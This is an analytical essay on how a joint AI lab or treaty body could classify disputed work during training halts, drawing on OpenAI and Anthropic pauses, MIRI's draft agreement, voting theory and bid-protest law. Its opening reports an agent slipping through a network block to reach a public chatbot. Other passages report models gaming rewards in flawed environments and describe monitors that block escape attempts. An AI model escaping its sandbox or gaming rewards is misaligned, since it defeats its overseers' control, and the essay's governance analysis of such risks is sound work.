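In September an OpenAI agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the system blocking its access to the live internet and used it to reach a public chatbot. In its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't do this. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Inference means running a model that already exists.

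The sentence has two readings. If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, OpenAI stopped all training of these models. If it applies to the whole list, the company could still train them on text without tools. Most press coverage took the first reading, as in KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The reason for the pause fits the second reading somewhat better, because a model without tools can't exploit a gap in a network.

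The words "defined broadly" show that the company wanted its staff to treat doubtful cases as covered. That wording is useful inside one organisation, where an engineer who isn't sure whether a calculator counts as a tool can ask a manager. In a council of governments, members who voted for the halt would read "broadly" to include almost everything, while those who voted against it would ask for a definition. It would be safer to say in the motion that work that might involve tools is covered until the technical body clears it.

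OpenAI set two conditions for ending the pause. It had to verify that the gap was closed and complete more red-teaming, in which testers attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses. By 18 November it was describing how it trains its most advanced models without live internet access, which suggests that training had resumed. But OpenAI decided not to resume training the model whose run caused the incident, even though the reward system had correctly penalised the behaviour.

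These conditions are factual, so engineers can determine without a vote whether they have been met. That makes them a better way to end a halt than the deadline for the 2025 pathogen pause, which passed without any effect. But OpenAI also decides whether it has met them. If a joint lab's managers had that power, they could end a halt the council had ordered whenever they chose to declare the problem solved.

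### Anthropic's risky environments

Anthropic defined its pause by training environment rather than by purpose or tool. It paused training of unreleased models in reinforcement learning environments that it considered higher-risk. The company said it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed systems in which models work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

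This approach suits a register, since each environment can have its own entry and risk rating. Anthropic could then restart most of the training while some environments waited for a manual review and others for a better monitor. A member government that objected to one environment would have no reason to stop the rest. But an environment's risk depends on the model inside it, so the ratings need updating whenever a more capable model arrives.

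Anthropic had already tried something like a register check. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff were producing environments faster than the company's review system could vet them, and some environments let a model cheat, for example by earning the reward without doing the task. In April the company froze all changes to its environments for about a month, rebuilt its review process, and required staff to have every repaired environment recertified before using it. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments and reinstated those only after fixing them.

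Even so, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms, so models trained in flawed environments for longer than they should have. The company is now making warnings harder to dismiss.

This supports the officials who objected in 2025 when NIH staff shortened a list of potentially dangerous projects. But Anthropic didn't publish how many warnings its reviewers wrongly dismissed, and they may have been under more time pressure than NIH's reviewers. It is probably better to have a second person check each dismissal, so that the experts can still clear harmless work.

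### Half an hour to clear a flag

Both companies also need a rule for individual incidents in which a monitor reports that a model may be doing something forbidden. In these cases, the interim status lasts minutes instead of months.

If OpenAI's monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The activity may therefore continue briefly under the lenient rule, but the stricter rule then applies by default. OpenAI aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so the pause could come about an hour after detection.

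Anthropic's monitor for tests of unreleased models is stricter. When it detects an attempt to escape the test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. This is safer because an AI agent can do a lot of damage in an hour, but every false alarm interrupts legitimate work. A joint lab could use the automatic block where a model might reach outside systems, and the 30-minute rule where the worst result is some wasted training.

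These procedures work because a small team can answer a narrow technical question quickly, but no team could settle the dispute over the coding model in half an hour. For such cases, a lab could do what Anthropic did in February when it noticed that a model was learning to game its rewards. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a saved copy that predated the problem.

A joint lab could let a disputed training run continue if it agrees to delete the results should the ruling go against the run. The members who support the run would lose no time if the ruling went their way, and they would gain little by delaying it. But deletion only undoes changes to the model. It can't undo an attack on another company's systems or make researchers forget what they learned, so the lab should limit this option to training in sealed systems.

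### A panel to verify AGI

OpenAI has also had to settle a disputed label with Microsoft, a major investor. Under their contract, several of Microsoft's rights were to end once OpenAI achieved AGI, so OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI early and Microsoft by denying it. The earlier terms let OpenAI's board decide whether AGI had been achieved.

In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified one. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last until 2032, even if the panel verified a declaration sooner.

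A declaration had no effect until the panel confirmed it, which protected the partner that would lose from it. But the panel could only respond to OpenAI and could not raise the question itself. The companies did not announce how they would choose the experts or how long a ruling could take.

The panel became much less important in April 2026, when the companies announced revised terms. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030 regardless of its technological progress, so a ruling on AGI would no longer end them. It is unclear whether the panel still has any role.

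Replacing the label with a date is a simple way to end an argument about money. A joint lab could do this for some of its own terms, such as how long members share a model's profits. A date would not work for the deployment vote, because a model's danger depends on what it can do, not the year.

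## A draft US–China agreement: approved techniques and member vetoes

OpenAI and Anthropic could restart their paused training as soon as they judged it safe, because they needed nobody else's approval. Two rival governments that shared a halt would not trust each other to make that judgement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, has worked out in unusual detail who would classify AI work under such a halt. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from November 2025, is a full treaty text with a commentary on each article.

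The agreement would halt large-scale AI training until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which MIRI thinks could take decades. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Companies and governments would keep their own chips and models, so the agreement would not create a joint lab, but the US and Chinese governments would run the halt together and each could block the other. MIRI concedes that the political will for this doesn't exist yet. The draft is therefore useful for studying how a set of rules fits together, but not for predicting how governments would behave under them.

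### Two governments with a veto each

An Executive Council governs the agreement. Its first members are the United States and China, which may admit others later. The Council needs consensus for all "proactive" decisions, a term the draft doesn't define, and a change fails if the members can't agree on it.

The Council oversees a technical body that tracks chips, monitors training runs and updates the detailed rules. The Council appoints the body's Director-General for four years and can recall them. Either Council member can veto any of the body's decisions. This is meant to let experts act quickly while the two powers keep control.

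A Council decision needs both members' approval, while a decision of the technical body stands until one of them vetoes it, so a member's silence blocks only a Council decision. The technical body may change "specific definitions and implementation methods", but a "fundamental" revision needs an amendment, which both members must approve. Nobody has the job of deciding whether a revision is fundamental. The commentary suggests borrowing the Chemical Weapons Convention's language on technical changes, which would help most if the new text also specified which changes must go through each procedure.

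The technical body's Research Controls division classifies research. Each member country sends a representative to the division, so it is more political than the staff chemists who assessed the nerve agents in 2018 and 2019. The draft doesn't specify how the representatives would settle a disagreement.

### Three bands of training

Anyone may carry out a training run of up to 10^22 operations without telling the technical body. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval, and the agreement bans anything larger. The upper limit is a tenth of the compute at which the EU presumes a model is risky, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24, would exceed it. The lower limit is about what 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do in a week. The 16 chips together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Owners would have to put any larger cluster in a monitored facility.

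Before a run in the middle band, the developer's government reports it to the technical body and provides all the training code, supervised access to the data, and an estimate of the compute. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector at the site must then approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or require modifications. The technical body also approves a set of small changes in advance, which engineers can make during the run and report as they go. A joint lab could likewise approve small changes in advance to avoid a new classification dispute every time a researcher adjusts an experiment.

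Post-training, the further training of an existing model, has a separate limit of 10^23 operations. This creates a dispute over labels, because the agreement bans a run of 5 × 10^23 operations if it is post-training, but the inspectors may approve it if it is pre-training, the initial training of a new model. Under the draft's definitions, pre-training comes before any adaptation to a task or subject. A company that wanted to train its new model on another large batch of scientific papers would presumably call this the last stage of pre-training. The label is clear for models older than the agreement, because all further training of them counts as post-training.

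### The approved list

The technical body keeps a list of approved techniques, and runs above 10^22 may use only those. A technique could be a model design, a way of selecting data or a method of rewarding good answers.

A technique that isn't on the list is off limits for these runs until the technical body adds it, so the rule covers a dangerous new method even before anyone notices it. The chemical schedules work the other way, exempting unlisted chemicals from routine declarations. Finding an unlisted technique in a declared run would also be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

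As with the Novichok entries, how well the list works depends largely on how broadly the technical body writes it. A single entry for "reinforcement learning" would allow powerful new variants, while a separate entry for each variant would make engineers apply for permission often. The draft contains no sample entries, so it's hard to tell which problem would be worse.

The list also doesn't apply to runs below 10^22 operations, where researchers do much of their inventing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop, or about 10^21 operations. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would often need a run large enough for the inspectors to see.

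Article VIII, which covers the small-scale work, restricts research that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. The Research Controls division classifies this research as "controlled" or "banned". Controlled research may continue, but the researcher's government monitors it and the division can review it. Nobody may carry out, fund, teach or publish banned research. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, is unrestricted as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

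### Exceptions, and a presumption about motive

The technical body can grant exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving cars, medical technology and anything else the Director-General considers safe. An exception can allow a supervised run above 10^24, or give runs in the middle band a presumption of approval from the technical body. It's unclear whether that presumption would bind the two inspectors, whose approval is a separate requirement.

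An exception doesn't need either member's consent, though either can veto it. The technical body must share everything it knows with both governments, so they should learn of any exception, but the draft sets no waiting period between granting an exception and using it. A joint lab that let its experts grant exceptions should probably add a waiting period of about a week, because a veto has little effect after a run has finished.

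If AI development breaks the training limits without the technical body's authorisation, the parties must assume that its aim is to create superintelligence. Without this rule, an accuser would have to prove what the developer intended. That would be nearly impossible with a half-trained model, especially since the draft defines superintelligence operationally as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

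The presumption matters because Article XII permits states to sabotage the computers of projects that aim at superintelligence and, as a last resort, to attack their datacentres, if the evidence is credible and the action is necessary and proportionate. Suppose a group of hospitals used 2 × 10^24 operations to train a model that reads medical scans, without asking for an exception. The agreement would treat the hospitals as aiming at superintelligence, and it has no procedure for rebutting this. The EU, by contrast, lets a company argue against its compute presumption. An attack on the hospitals would plainly be disproportionate, so the conditions on force would rule it out. But the hospitals would have done much better to ask first, and the rule presumably exists to make developers do that.

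The presumption is tied to the limits on training. It therefore doesn't apply to someone who does banned research on a few chips.

### One optimiser, from experiment to veto

An optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Suppose an American firm that makes software for reading medical scans invents one that halves the compute it needs. The optimiser would work just as well for chatbots. It would go through the system like this:

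1. The firm tests the optimiser in runs below 10^22, which need no approval. Its purpose is medical, which suggests that the research is unrestricted. But Article VIII covers methods that "dramatically reduce" the compute needed for general-purpose AI, and half might count as dramatic. The firm asks the Research Controls division. The draft gives the division no deadline and doesn't make the firm stop while it waits.
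2. The division classifies the research as controlled. The firm continues under the American government's monitoring.
3. The firm plans a run of 10^23 operations. The inspectors find that the optimiser isn't on the approved list, so the run can't start. The firm could use an older, listed optimiser and spend 2 × 10^23 operations instead, which is still within the limit for a new model.
4. The technical body decides to add the optimiser to the list. China vetoes the addition, and the optimiser stays off.
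5. New tests suggest that the optimiser would let people train far more capable general models on small clusters. The Director-General moves it from controlled to banned, with immediate effect, and the firm stops all work on it.
6. After thirty days, China wants to keep the ban and the United States doesn't. The ban lapses, the research is controlled again, and the firm resumes its small experiments.

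The United States failed to get the optimiser approved for large runs, and China failed to get it banned from small ones, so both existing rules stayed in place.

### Thirty days, then the old rule

The Director-General may immediately change the compute limits, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

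It isn't clear whether an emergency change is guaranteed to last thirty days. Each member has a general veto over the technical body's decisions, so on a literal reading the United States could have cancelled the ban on the optimiser on its first day. That would defeat much of the purpose of an emergency power, and the drafters may have meant the veto to apply only when the thirty days end. MIRI's *Summary*, a short May 2026 guide to the agreement, describes emergency changes as lasting "up to" thirty days, which fits both readings.

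The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, according to an estimate in the draft's commentary. If researchers made a similar advance under the agreement, the Director-General could lower the reporting threshold by the same factor, from 10^22 operations to about 1.4 × 10^21. If one member then refused to extend the change, the threshold would return to 10^22, and anyone could achieve in an unreported run what used to require 7.2 × 10^22 operations and the approval of two inspectors.

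A lapse does less damage for larger runs, because a worried member's inspector can still refuse each one before it starts. The draft has no rule that lets an inspector withdraw approval after that. The technical body can pause a run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring shows worrying abilities or behaviour. A pause has no thirty-day limit, but either member can veto it. China could therefore keep an American run from starting, but it couldn't stop the run later if the United States vetoed the pause.

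The rules for removing a technique from the approved list have a similar weakness. The emergency power doesn't expressly cover the list, so the Director-General would have to use the ordinary procedure, pause the runs that used the technique, or ban research on it. The table shows what happens when the two members disagree.

| Proposed step | How one member blocks it | Rule that then applies |
|---|---|---|
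| Start a run between 10^22 and 10^24 | Its inspector refuses | Strict: the run doesn't start |
| Add a technique to the list | Veto | Strict: large runs can't use it |
| Grant an exception | Veto | Strict: the normal limits apply |
| Remove a technique from the list | Veto | Lenient: large runs can still use it |
| Keep an emergency restriction after thirty days | It withholds approval | Lenient: the earlier rule returns |
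| Pause a run already under way | Veto | Lenient: the run continues |

The commentary argues that the agreement would resist short-term pressure to weaken it, because the Council can do so only by consensus. This is right about the limits as written, but a fixed limit becomes looser in practice as methods improve. On the historical trend that the commentary cites, the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. If that continued for two years, a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what used to take 9 × 10^24. The research restrictions are meant to slow this trend, but if they worked badly, a member that wanted looser rules would only have to veto every update to the limits.

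There is also a reason to let emergency restrictions lapse. The commentary warns that overzealous officials could impose misguided restrictions that inconvenience the public for little benefit. If a restriction stayed in force until both members agreed to lift it, one cautious official with one government's support could ban a harmless technique indefinitely. A joint lab with more than two members has better options. It could, for example, let a restriction continue only with the support of a third of the votes. No government could then keep or lift the restriction alone, provided that each holds less than a third of the votes.

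The Director-General might also avoid the thirty-day limit by presenting a ban as an interpretation of the existing rules. The Research Controls division may "interpret and clarify" the boundary between controlled and banned research, and its interpretations don't expire. If the division announced that the optimiser had been banned research all along, the ban would last until a member vetoed it. The United States would have to object openly to end the ban, whereas under the emergency procedure it could let the ban lapse by doing nothing. Some governments would find it uncomfortable to object, particularly after a frightening test result. A lab that wants an effective emergency limit should therefore apply it to any ruling that changes what researchers may do, including one labelled an interpretation.

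### A dispute procedure without a neutral judge

The governments could use Article XI, on disputes, for disagreements over classification, because it covers "ambiguous situations" as well as suspected breaches. A government with a concern sends it to the other government, the Director-General and the Council. The other government has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If this doesn't settle the matter, the first government can ask the Council to help adjudicate. The Council can have the technical body collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.

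China could use this procedure to argue that the American firm's optimiser was banned research. It would get an explanation within five days, but probably no ruling. The Council has no deadline for ruling, and if a ruling counts as a "proactive" decision, the United States would have to agree to it. MIRI describes the Council as a possible neutral arbitrator. That is plausible in a dispute between other countries, such as India and Brazil, but not in one between the Council's two members.

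Other countries can also raise concerns, and the Council may invite some of them to its discussions, but they have no vote. The firm can't use Article XI because only governments can. It can appeal to the Research Controls division, which made the decision, to clarify or move a boundary.

The firm's work could also continue throughout, because nothing in Article XI suspends a disputed activity. The hope expressed in the commentary is that the short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for an answer before they sabotage or attack anything. That hope is reasonable given a five-day deadline, but the deadline covers only the explanation. If the Council then deadlocks, the worried government must either accept the lenient rule or take its own protective measures. A joint lab would do better to suspend the disputed part of an activity if a set number of members are not satisfied with the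 explanation.

### Pressure on the people who draw the line

Soon after the draft appeared, a reader objected in an online discussion that the people who define forbidden research would face heavy pressure to restrict less, and could easily pretend to have drawn a good boundary when they hadn't. The possible tests the reader proposed included making developers declare a specific task, such as driving a car, and banning any system that would work well if other researchers copied it into a different field.

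Whoever chose between these tests would in effect decide whether to allow work on the optimiser. The first test would probably allow it, because the firm has a specific task, reading scans. The second would ban it, because the optimiser works equally well for chatbots.

One of the draft's authors replied that they had no good answers yet about the details of Article VIII and might spend a couple of months on the question. The vetoes address part of the objection, since China could block a loose boundary that American companies had lobbied for, and the United States could block one that Chinese companies had lobbied for. They would not help if companies in both countries wanted the same loose boundary, because no other government has a vote.

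The approved list should withstand this kind of pressure better than Article VIII. Officials have to add an entry to loosen the list, which the other member can see and veto, whereas they may be able to loosen Article VIII just by deciding that a reduction in compute isn't "dramatic". An earlier version of the treaty had no approved list and relied on a more centralised international authority.

MIRI doesn't appear to have changed the classification rules in 2026. The May summary repeats the vetoes, the approval by two inspectors and the split between controlled and prohibited research. It leaves out the approved list, but it is heavily abbreviated, so the omission probably doesn't signal a change. In July, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* appeared in the IASEAI conference proceedings, and its abstract describes the same framework.

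Scher, who also worked on the draft, returned to research restrictions in a June 2026 paper on how to verify them, which leaves open what research they should cover. The paper lists 28 possible mechanisms, some of which aren't ready to use. In one, laboratories register their plans for controlled research in advance and the authorities review them. This would add a register of declared activities to the draft's other methods. It would also give the Research Controls division a chance to classify the optimiser before the firm built it.

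In another mechanism, an AI system reads an organisation's code and flags possible violations. In the paper's example, it reports that some code is restricted research because it contains a novel training algorithm. That test is much stricter than Article VIII's, which requires a new method to "significantly" increase abilities or "dramatically" reduce compute. It would restrict the optimiser from the first day, as well as a new algorithm that turned out to be useless. Scher points out that inspectors would have to ensure that the review happened every time and that nobody could trick the AI. They would also need to check which definition it was applying, or the people who configured the software would set the boundary that the two governments had left open.

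## The four methods applied to the same disputes

In MIRI's draft, each of the two governments can block the other, so most disputes leave the existing rule in force. In a joint lab with weighted votes, the results would depend on the lab's method. In the three invented disputes below, the governments, votes and facts stay the same while the method changes.

- Fine-tuning run: the council has halted "training", and a team wants five days to fine-tune an older model to find bugs in the lab's monitoring software.
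- Coding model: no halt is in force, and forty engineers want to spend 90 days using a new model to write training code for its successor.
- Outside testers: twelve security specialists want 21 days of access to an unreleased model, through a connection that doesn't let them copy it.

The members disagree about whether the halt covers the fine-tuning run, and about whether the coding work and the testers' access count as deployments. A competent lawyer could argue either side of each dispute, and the comparison of the four methods doesn't depend on who is right.

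The United States, with 52% of the vote, wants all three to go ahead, and the members with the other 48% object. The United States must have voted for the halt, since the others couldn't have passed it alone, but it denies that the halt covers older models. A technical body takes 10 days to rule, and the council takes 30 days to meet and vote, though these times are also invented.

### Two votes of 52%

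If members take disputes straight to the council, an objecting government acts first by asking for a vote on the activity's label. The activity either waits 30 days or goes ahead without waiting, depending on the lab's rule for interim status.

If a simple majority decides which vote an activity needs, the United States can use its 52% to classify the testers' access as ordinary business and then to approve it, as it can with the coding model. It could approve a release to a million customers in the same way by calling it a trial. A member with 52% can therefore exempt any action from the two-thirds rule.

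Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, studied which voting rules survive when the voters can change them. They call a two-thirds rule that a simple majority can amend "inherently unstable". California had such a rule for school bonds, which needed two-thirds of the vote, while a ballot proposition to change the rule needed only a simple majority. In 2000, Proposition 39 passed with 53.4% of the vote and cut the threshold for school bonds to 55%.

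Their model gives every voter one vote. Weighted votes make the problem worse, because in this lab a single government is the majority.

The logic of the seabed clause requires a two-thirds vote to relax the rule. If that threshold applies, the United States needs partners to vote with it on the coding model and the testers, and the likely abuse is again that it would trade computing time for their votes.

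The United States can still clear the fine-tuning run alone because, by the same logic, it takes only half the vote to exempt an activity from a halt that passes by a simple majority. To prevent that, the lab would need a halt threshold below half.

Barberà and Jackson point out that with a threshold below half, two opposing camps can keep reversing each other's decisions. If 40% could put the run under the halt and 40% could take it out, the members could stop and restart it at every meeting. To prevent this, taking it out would have to require more than 60%.

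### Arguing before the project exists

Members gain nothing from a last-minute vote on the rule if that vote needs the same majority as the decision itself. This follows from the arithmetic behind the seabed clause, and Barberà and Jackson reach the same result. Members therefore have more to gain from fighting over the rules early, before they know exactly which projects they will want. In a lab with a register of declared activities, they would do this by fighting over the register's entries.

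The lab's managers first draft the entries, perhaps months before a dispute. One entry might let staff fine-tune an older model during a halt if the run uses less than 1% of the model's original training compute. Another might let up to 20 named outsiders test a model without a deployment vote. A fine-tuning run or outside test that fits these descriptions can start without delay.

The coding model shows how managers could abuse the register. An entry for "staff use of models for programming" might date from when the best model could write only short pieces of code. The new model can write a whole training program, and the entry's wording still covers that use. Managers could also divide a large project into several small ones that each fit a lenient entry.

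The coalition that adopts the register controls the result. If a simple majority is enough, the United States can adopt all three lenient entries on its own before anyone proposes the projects. It needs partners if entries that exempt work from the deployment vote require two-thirds.

Each member's preferences for the register depend on how cautious it expects to be compared with the others. In Barberà and Jackson's model, voters who are all equally unlikely to want change still prefer simple majority rule, but a voter who expects to favour change more often than the rest prefers a lower threshold. So even a cautious American government might want broad exemptions if it expected its partners to be more cautious.

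Requiring a two-thirds vote to change the register doesn't always protect it either. In one of their examples, 11 of 16 voters almost always want change and five almost never do. The 11 make up more than two-thirds, so they can change the rule without the other five. The lab's nine founders together hold 67% of the vote. If they came to share an interest in using models internally, they could permanently exempt that use over every other member's objections.

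In this model, a rule that only a unanimous vote can change is safer when ordinary business needs a simple majority. But a lab with that rule could never correct a bad entry that even one government liked.

### Asking the experts

With a technical body, the process starts when the team submits its plan or the experts open a case themselves. If the lab suspends the activity in the meantime, the activity waits up to 10 days. For the fine-tuning run, that increases the total time from 5 days to up to 15.

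The experts could test whether the fine-tuned model had gained abilities beyond finding bugs, and whether the testers' connection prevented copying. Tests would help less with the coding model, because that dispute is mainly about what the members meant by "deployment".

The experts make the ruling, so members influence it through appointments. If a simple majority appoints the experts, the United States can choose all of them. If appointments require a two-thirds majority, anyone with just over a third of the votes can keep seats empty, which may be worse than a biased panel if nobody else can rule.

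The simplest abuse is for the team to give the experts an incomplete file. The team knows what the coding model will do, but unless the experts can read the lab's logs, they know only what the team has shown them.

### One small founder stops all three

Under the stricter-rule default, an activity stops as soon as someone objects to it. If any member may object, a founder with 1.9% of the vote can stop the fine-tuning run, the coding work and the testers on the same day.

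The halt lasts until someone rules on the dispute or the council holds the vote that the stricter rule requires. For the coding model and the testers, that is a deployment vote, which the United States can't win alone. But if an ordinary decision can lift or narrow the halt, the United States can exempt the fine-tuning run at the next council meeting, and the objection gives the smaller members a delay of 30 days.

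A government that doesn't care about the testers could abuse this by objecting to their access, then offering to drop the objection in return for a larger share of the computing time. Whether a lab should accept that risk depends on whether it loses more by waiting or by letting covered work continue.

### A cost test

American judges face this choice when someone asks them to stop an activity before a trial has established whether it is lawful. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, the appeals judge Posner (1986) gave a formula for choosing the decision with less expected harm, which multiplies the harm from each possible mistake by the chance of making it.

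For the lab, let p be the chance that the stricter rule truly covers the activity. L is the loss if a covered activity proceeds wrongly, and D is the cost of delaying one that isn't covered. Letting the activity continue has an expected cost of pL, and making it wait has an expected cost of (1 − p)D. Waiting is better when:

pL > (1 − p)D

The two sides are equal when p = D ÷ (L + D). With the illustrative values L = 100 and D = 2, p is 2 ÷ 102, or about 2%. At that threshold, a lab should make an activity wait even if it is 97% sure that the stricter rule doesn't cover the activity.

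The answer changes a lot with the activity. The numbers in this table are all invented, and D is the cost of a 10-day wait:

| Dispute | L | D | Waiting is better if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Outside testers, who may find a dangerous flaw | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| Fine-tuning run in a sealed system, with results the lab can delete | 10 | 2 | 17% |

The fine-tuning run has a lower L because the lab can undo most of the damage. In the original case, too, harm counted only if a later award of money couldn't repair it.

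Posner warned that judges usually can't quantify these factors, and he offered the formula as an aid to analysis, not as a new legal standard. *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, a law review article, still called his efforts "an abomination in theory and practice" and argued that judges should abandon the formula.

The objection is stronger in a lab than in a court, because the members would disagree about the inputs. If p is 5%, a government that puts L at 100 and D at 2 wants to wait. A government that thinks it is losing a race might put D at 20. That raises the break-even value of p to 17%, so it would want to continue. The members could agree on rough values for each kind of work in advance, before they knew whose project the test would delay.

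They would also have to agree on what p measures. In court, it is the chance that the party seeking the order will win at trial. If the lab used the chance of winning the final vote, and a simple majority decided the classification, p would be zero whenever the United States opposed the stricter label, and the default would never apply against the member it was meant to restrain. So p should be the chance that the treaty, read fairly, covers the activity.

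### When weak objections reverse the answer

The default works well only while a reasonable share of the objections are sound. If two of 20 objections concern activities that the stricter rule covers, p is 10%. With the same illustrative costs, making all 20 activities wait totals 18 × 2 = 36, while letting them all continue totals 2 × 100 = 200.

Another 180 objections, all to work that isn't covered, lower the chance that a given objection is sound to 1%. The loss from making everything wait is then 198 × 2 = 396, while the loss from letting everything continue is still 200. The lenient default has the smaller loss once there are more than 102 objections in total.

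A flood of objections would also lengthen the queue. If the experts can rule on two disputes a day, 20 objections take 10 days and 200 take 100 days. At a delay cost of 0.2 a day, D for the last activity in the queue rises from 2 to 20.

Governments that object to everything would therefore weaken the case for the rule that protects them. A member that disliked the default might even encourage weak objections to help it argue for abolishing the default.

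### How often people object when objecting stops the work

The US government has used a similar default in its contracting since 1984. If a company that loses a contract files a timely protest with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, the agency generally can't let the winner start until the GAO has decided. Patton, a senior GAO lawyer, testified to Congress in *Bid Protests* that companies protested at most 1.5% of the Defense Department's procurements between fiscal years 2020 and 2024. Total filings fell by about 32% over ten years.

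Many protests also have some merit. According to Crowell & Moring's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2025), companies filed 1,688 cases in fiscal 2025 and 52% of protesters got some relief. The GAO upheld only 53 protests, 14% of those it decided on the merits. Most of the relief therefore came from agencies that corrected their own mistakes, which shows that an objection can be useful without a ruling.

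This is good evidence that automatic suspension need not lead to a large number of objections, but it may not apply to a lab. A protester has to have a stake in the contract and may want more business from the same agency. A government that wanted to slow down the whole lab would have a reason to object to everything and would lose little by objecting.

Contractors also have a reason to abuse the protest system. A company that holds a contract and loses the next one often keeps working while its protest is pending. Many people in the market suspect such companies of protesting to earn more revenue, though Washington Technology's *Incumbents face new risks in filing bid protests under 2026 NDAA* (2025) adds "whether true or not".

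### Making obstruction harder

The GAO handles weak protests mainly by dismissing them early. In fiscal 2024 it decided 23% of protests on the merits and dismissed the rest, usually much earlier. Over ten years, protests that never became full cases took 23 days on average, and the others took 78. The overall average was about 42 days, eight times the length of the fine-tuning run, so a lab would need to be much faster.

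Early dismissal can make waiting the better choice again. If the experts dismissed 160 of the 180 weak objections after one day each, the loss from those delays would be 160 × 0.2 = 32. Forty objections would remain, including the two sound ones, and delaying the activities behind the other 38 would add a loss of 38 × 2 = 76. The total of 108 is well below 200. This assumes that the experts don't dismiss either sound objection and that the queue stays short.

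Patton writes that the GAO has never identified a protest as frivolous, because to do so it would have to find that the company had acted in bad faith. Instead, it dismisses protests that have no valid basis. A lab's experts should probably do the same, because member governments would tolerate being told they had given no evidence much better than a ruling about their motives.

Congress has added a penalty under which the Defense Department may withhold up to 5% of what it pays an existing contractor during an extension caused by the contractor's protest. The contractor forfeits the money only if the GAO dismisses the protest for having no reasonable legal or factual basis (Harrison, 2026, *Section 875 of the FY2026 NDAA*). The GAO believes a broader system in which losers pay could discourage companies from protesting or even from bidding.

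The lab could also require objectors to deposit computing time, which would go to the delayed team if the experts found no basis for the objection. Similarly, the company that won the order in Posner's case had to post a $5 million bond, which could compensate the other side if the order turned out to be wrong. Objectors' deposits should rise with their voting share, or they would deter the small founders and hardly affect the United States.

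**Several objectors.** A lab could require objectors to hold a combined 10% of the vote. The United States could then object alone, while six of the eight smaller founders would have to object together, if they hold equal shares. At 20%, even all eight would fall short. Requiring a set number of governments instead would treat founders more equally, but allies could agree to sign each other's objections.

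Requiring four founders to suspend a deployment is sensible. Four can already defeat a deployment vote under the main text of Forethought's proposal, so letting them suspend the coding work gives them little extra power. But four governments may need time to study a project before they commit themselves, so the lab could let two founders suspend it for 10 days and require four for anything longer. For a halt, any such number gives a minority more power than it has in the vote, because the other members' 48% can't stop the fine-tuning run if the United States wants it to continue.

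**Deadlines and expiry.** The cost test gives a rough limit on how long a ruling should take. With L at 100, p at 5% and a delay cost of 0.2 a day, waiting is worthwhile only if the ruling comes within about 26 days. The GAO's 100-day limit would be far too long for this lab, unless the doubts were much more serious.

A default that expires at the deadline gives the team a reason to stall, as the pathogen pause suggested. To counter this, the lab could start counting toward the deadline only when the team has handed over a complete file, so that every day the team holds something back adds a day to its own wait.

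The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner described this logic for contracts in 1989. They argued that the law should sometimes fill a gap in a contract with a "penalty default", a term that the better-informed party dislikes, to give that party a reason to reveal what it knows. The stricter rule gives the engineers who want to use the coding model a similar reason to describe their work, whereas a lenient default would let them gain by keeping quiet. The stricter rule works less well if a full description would show that the work is dangerous, because the team may prefer to wait or to disguise the project.

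**Pre-cleared categories.** Some work could be exempt from objections. According to Mondaq's *FY2025 NDAA Increases the Threshold for DoD Task Order Protests*, companies can't protest Defense Department task orders (orders under an existing larger contract) worth less than $35 million. Forethought has a similar exemption that lets members train models outside the joint project with up to 10^27 operations without the project's approval. This limit, which the project could change as methods improve, is 100 times the compute at which the EU presumes a model is risky.

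A pre-cleared category would let the fine-tuning run start at once, but a team could split one large run into many small ones to qualify, so the lab should count related runs together. Creating a category that covers possible deployments, such as access for outside testers, should require a two-thirds vote. Otherwise, the United States could create it alone.

**Emergency override.** An American agency can let a protested contract proceed if its head finds in writing that urgent and compelling circumstances won't permit waiting. A lab might need this for the testers, for example if attackers were already exploiting a flaw the testers could help find. But if managers could use it whenever they thought the work was in the lab's interest, they would use it for the coding model too.

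### What happens during an appeal

Suppose the experts rule on day 10 that none of the three activities is covered. The smaller members appeal, and the council decides 30 days later. The table shows the day each activity would finish if the council agreed with the experts.

| Activity | Continues throughout | Waits for the experts only | Waits for the council too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning run (5 days) | Day 5 | Day 15 | Day 45 |
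| Outside testers (21 days) | Day 21 | Day 31 | Day 61 |
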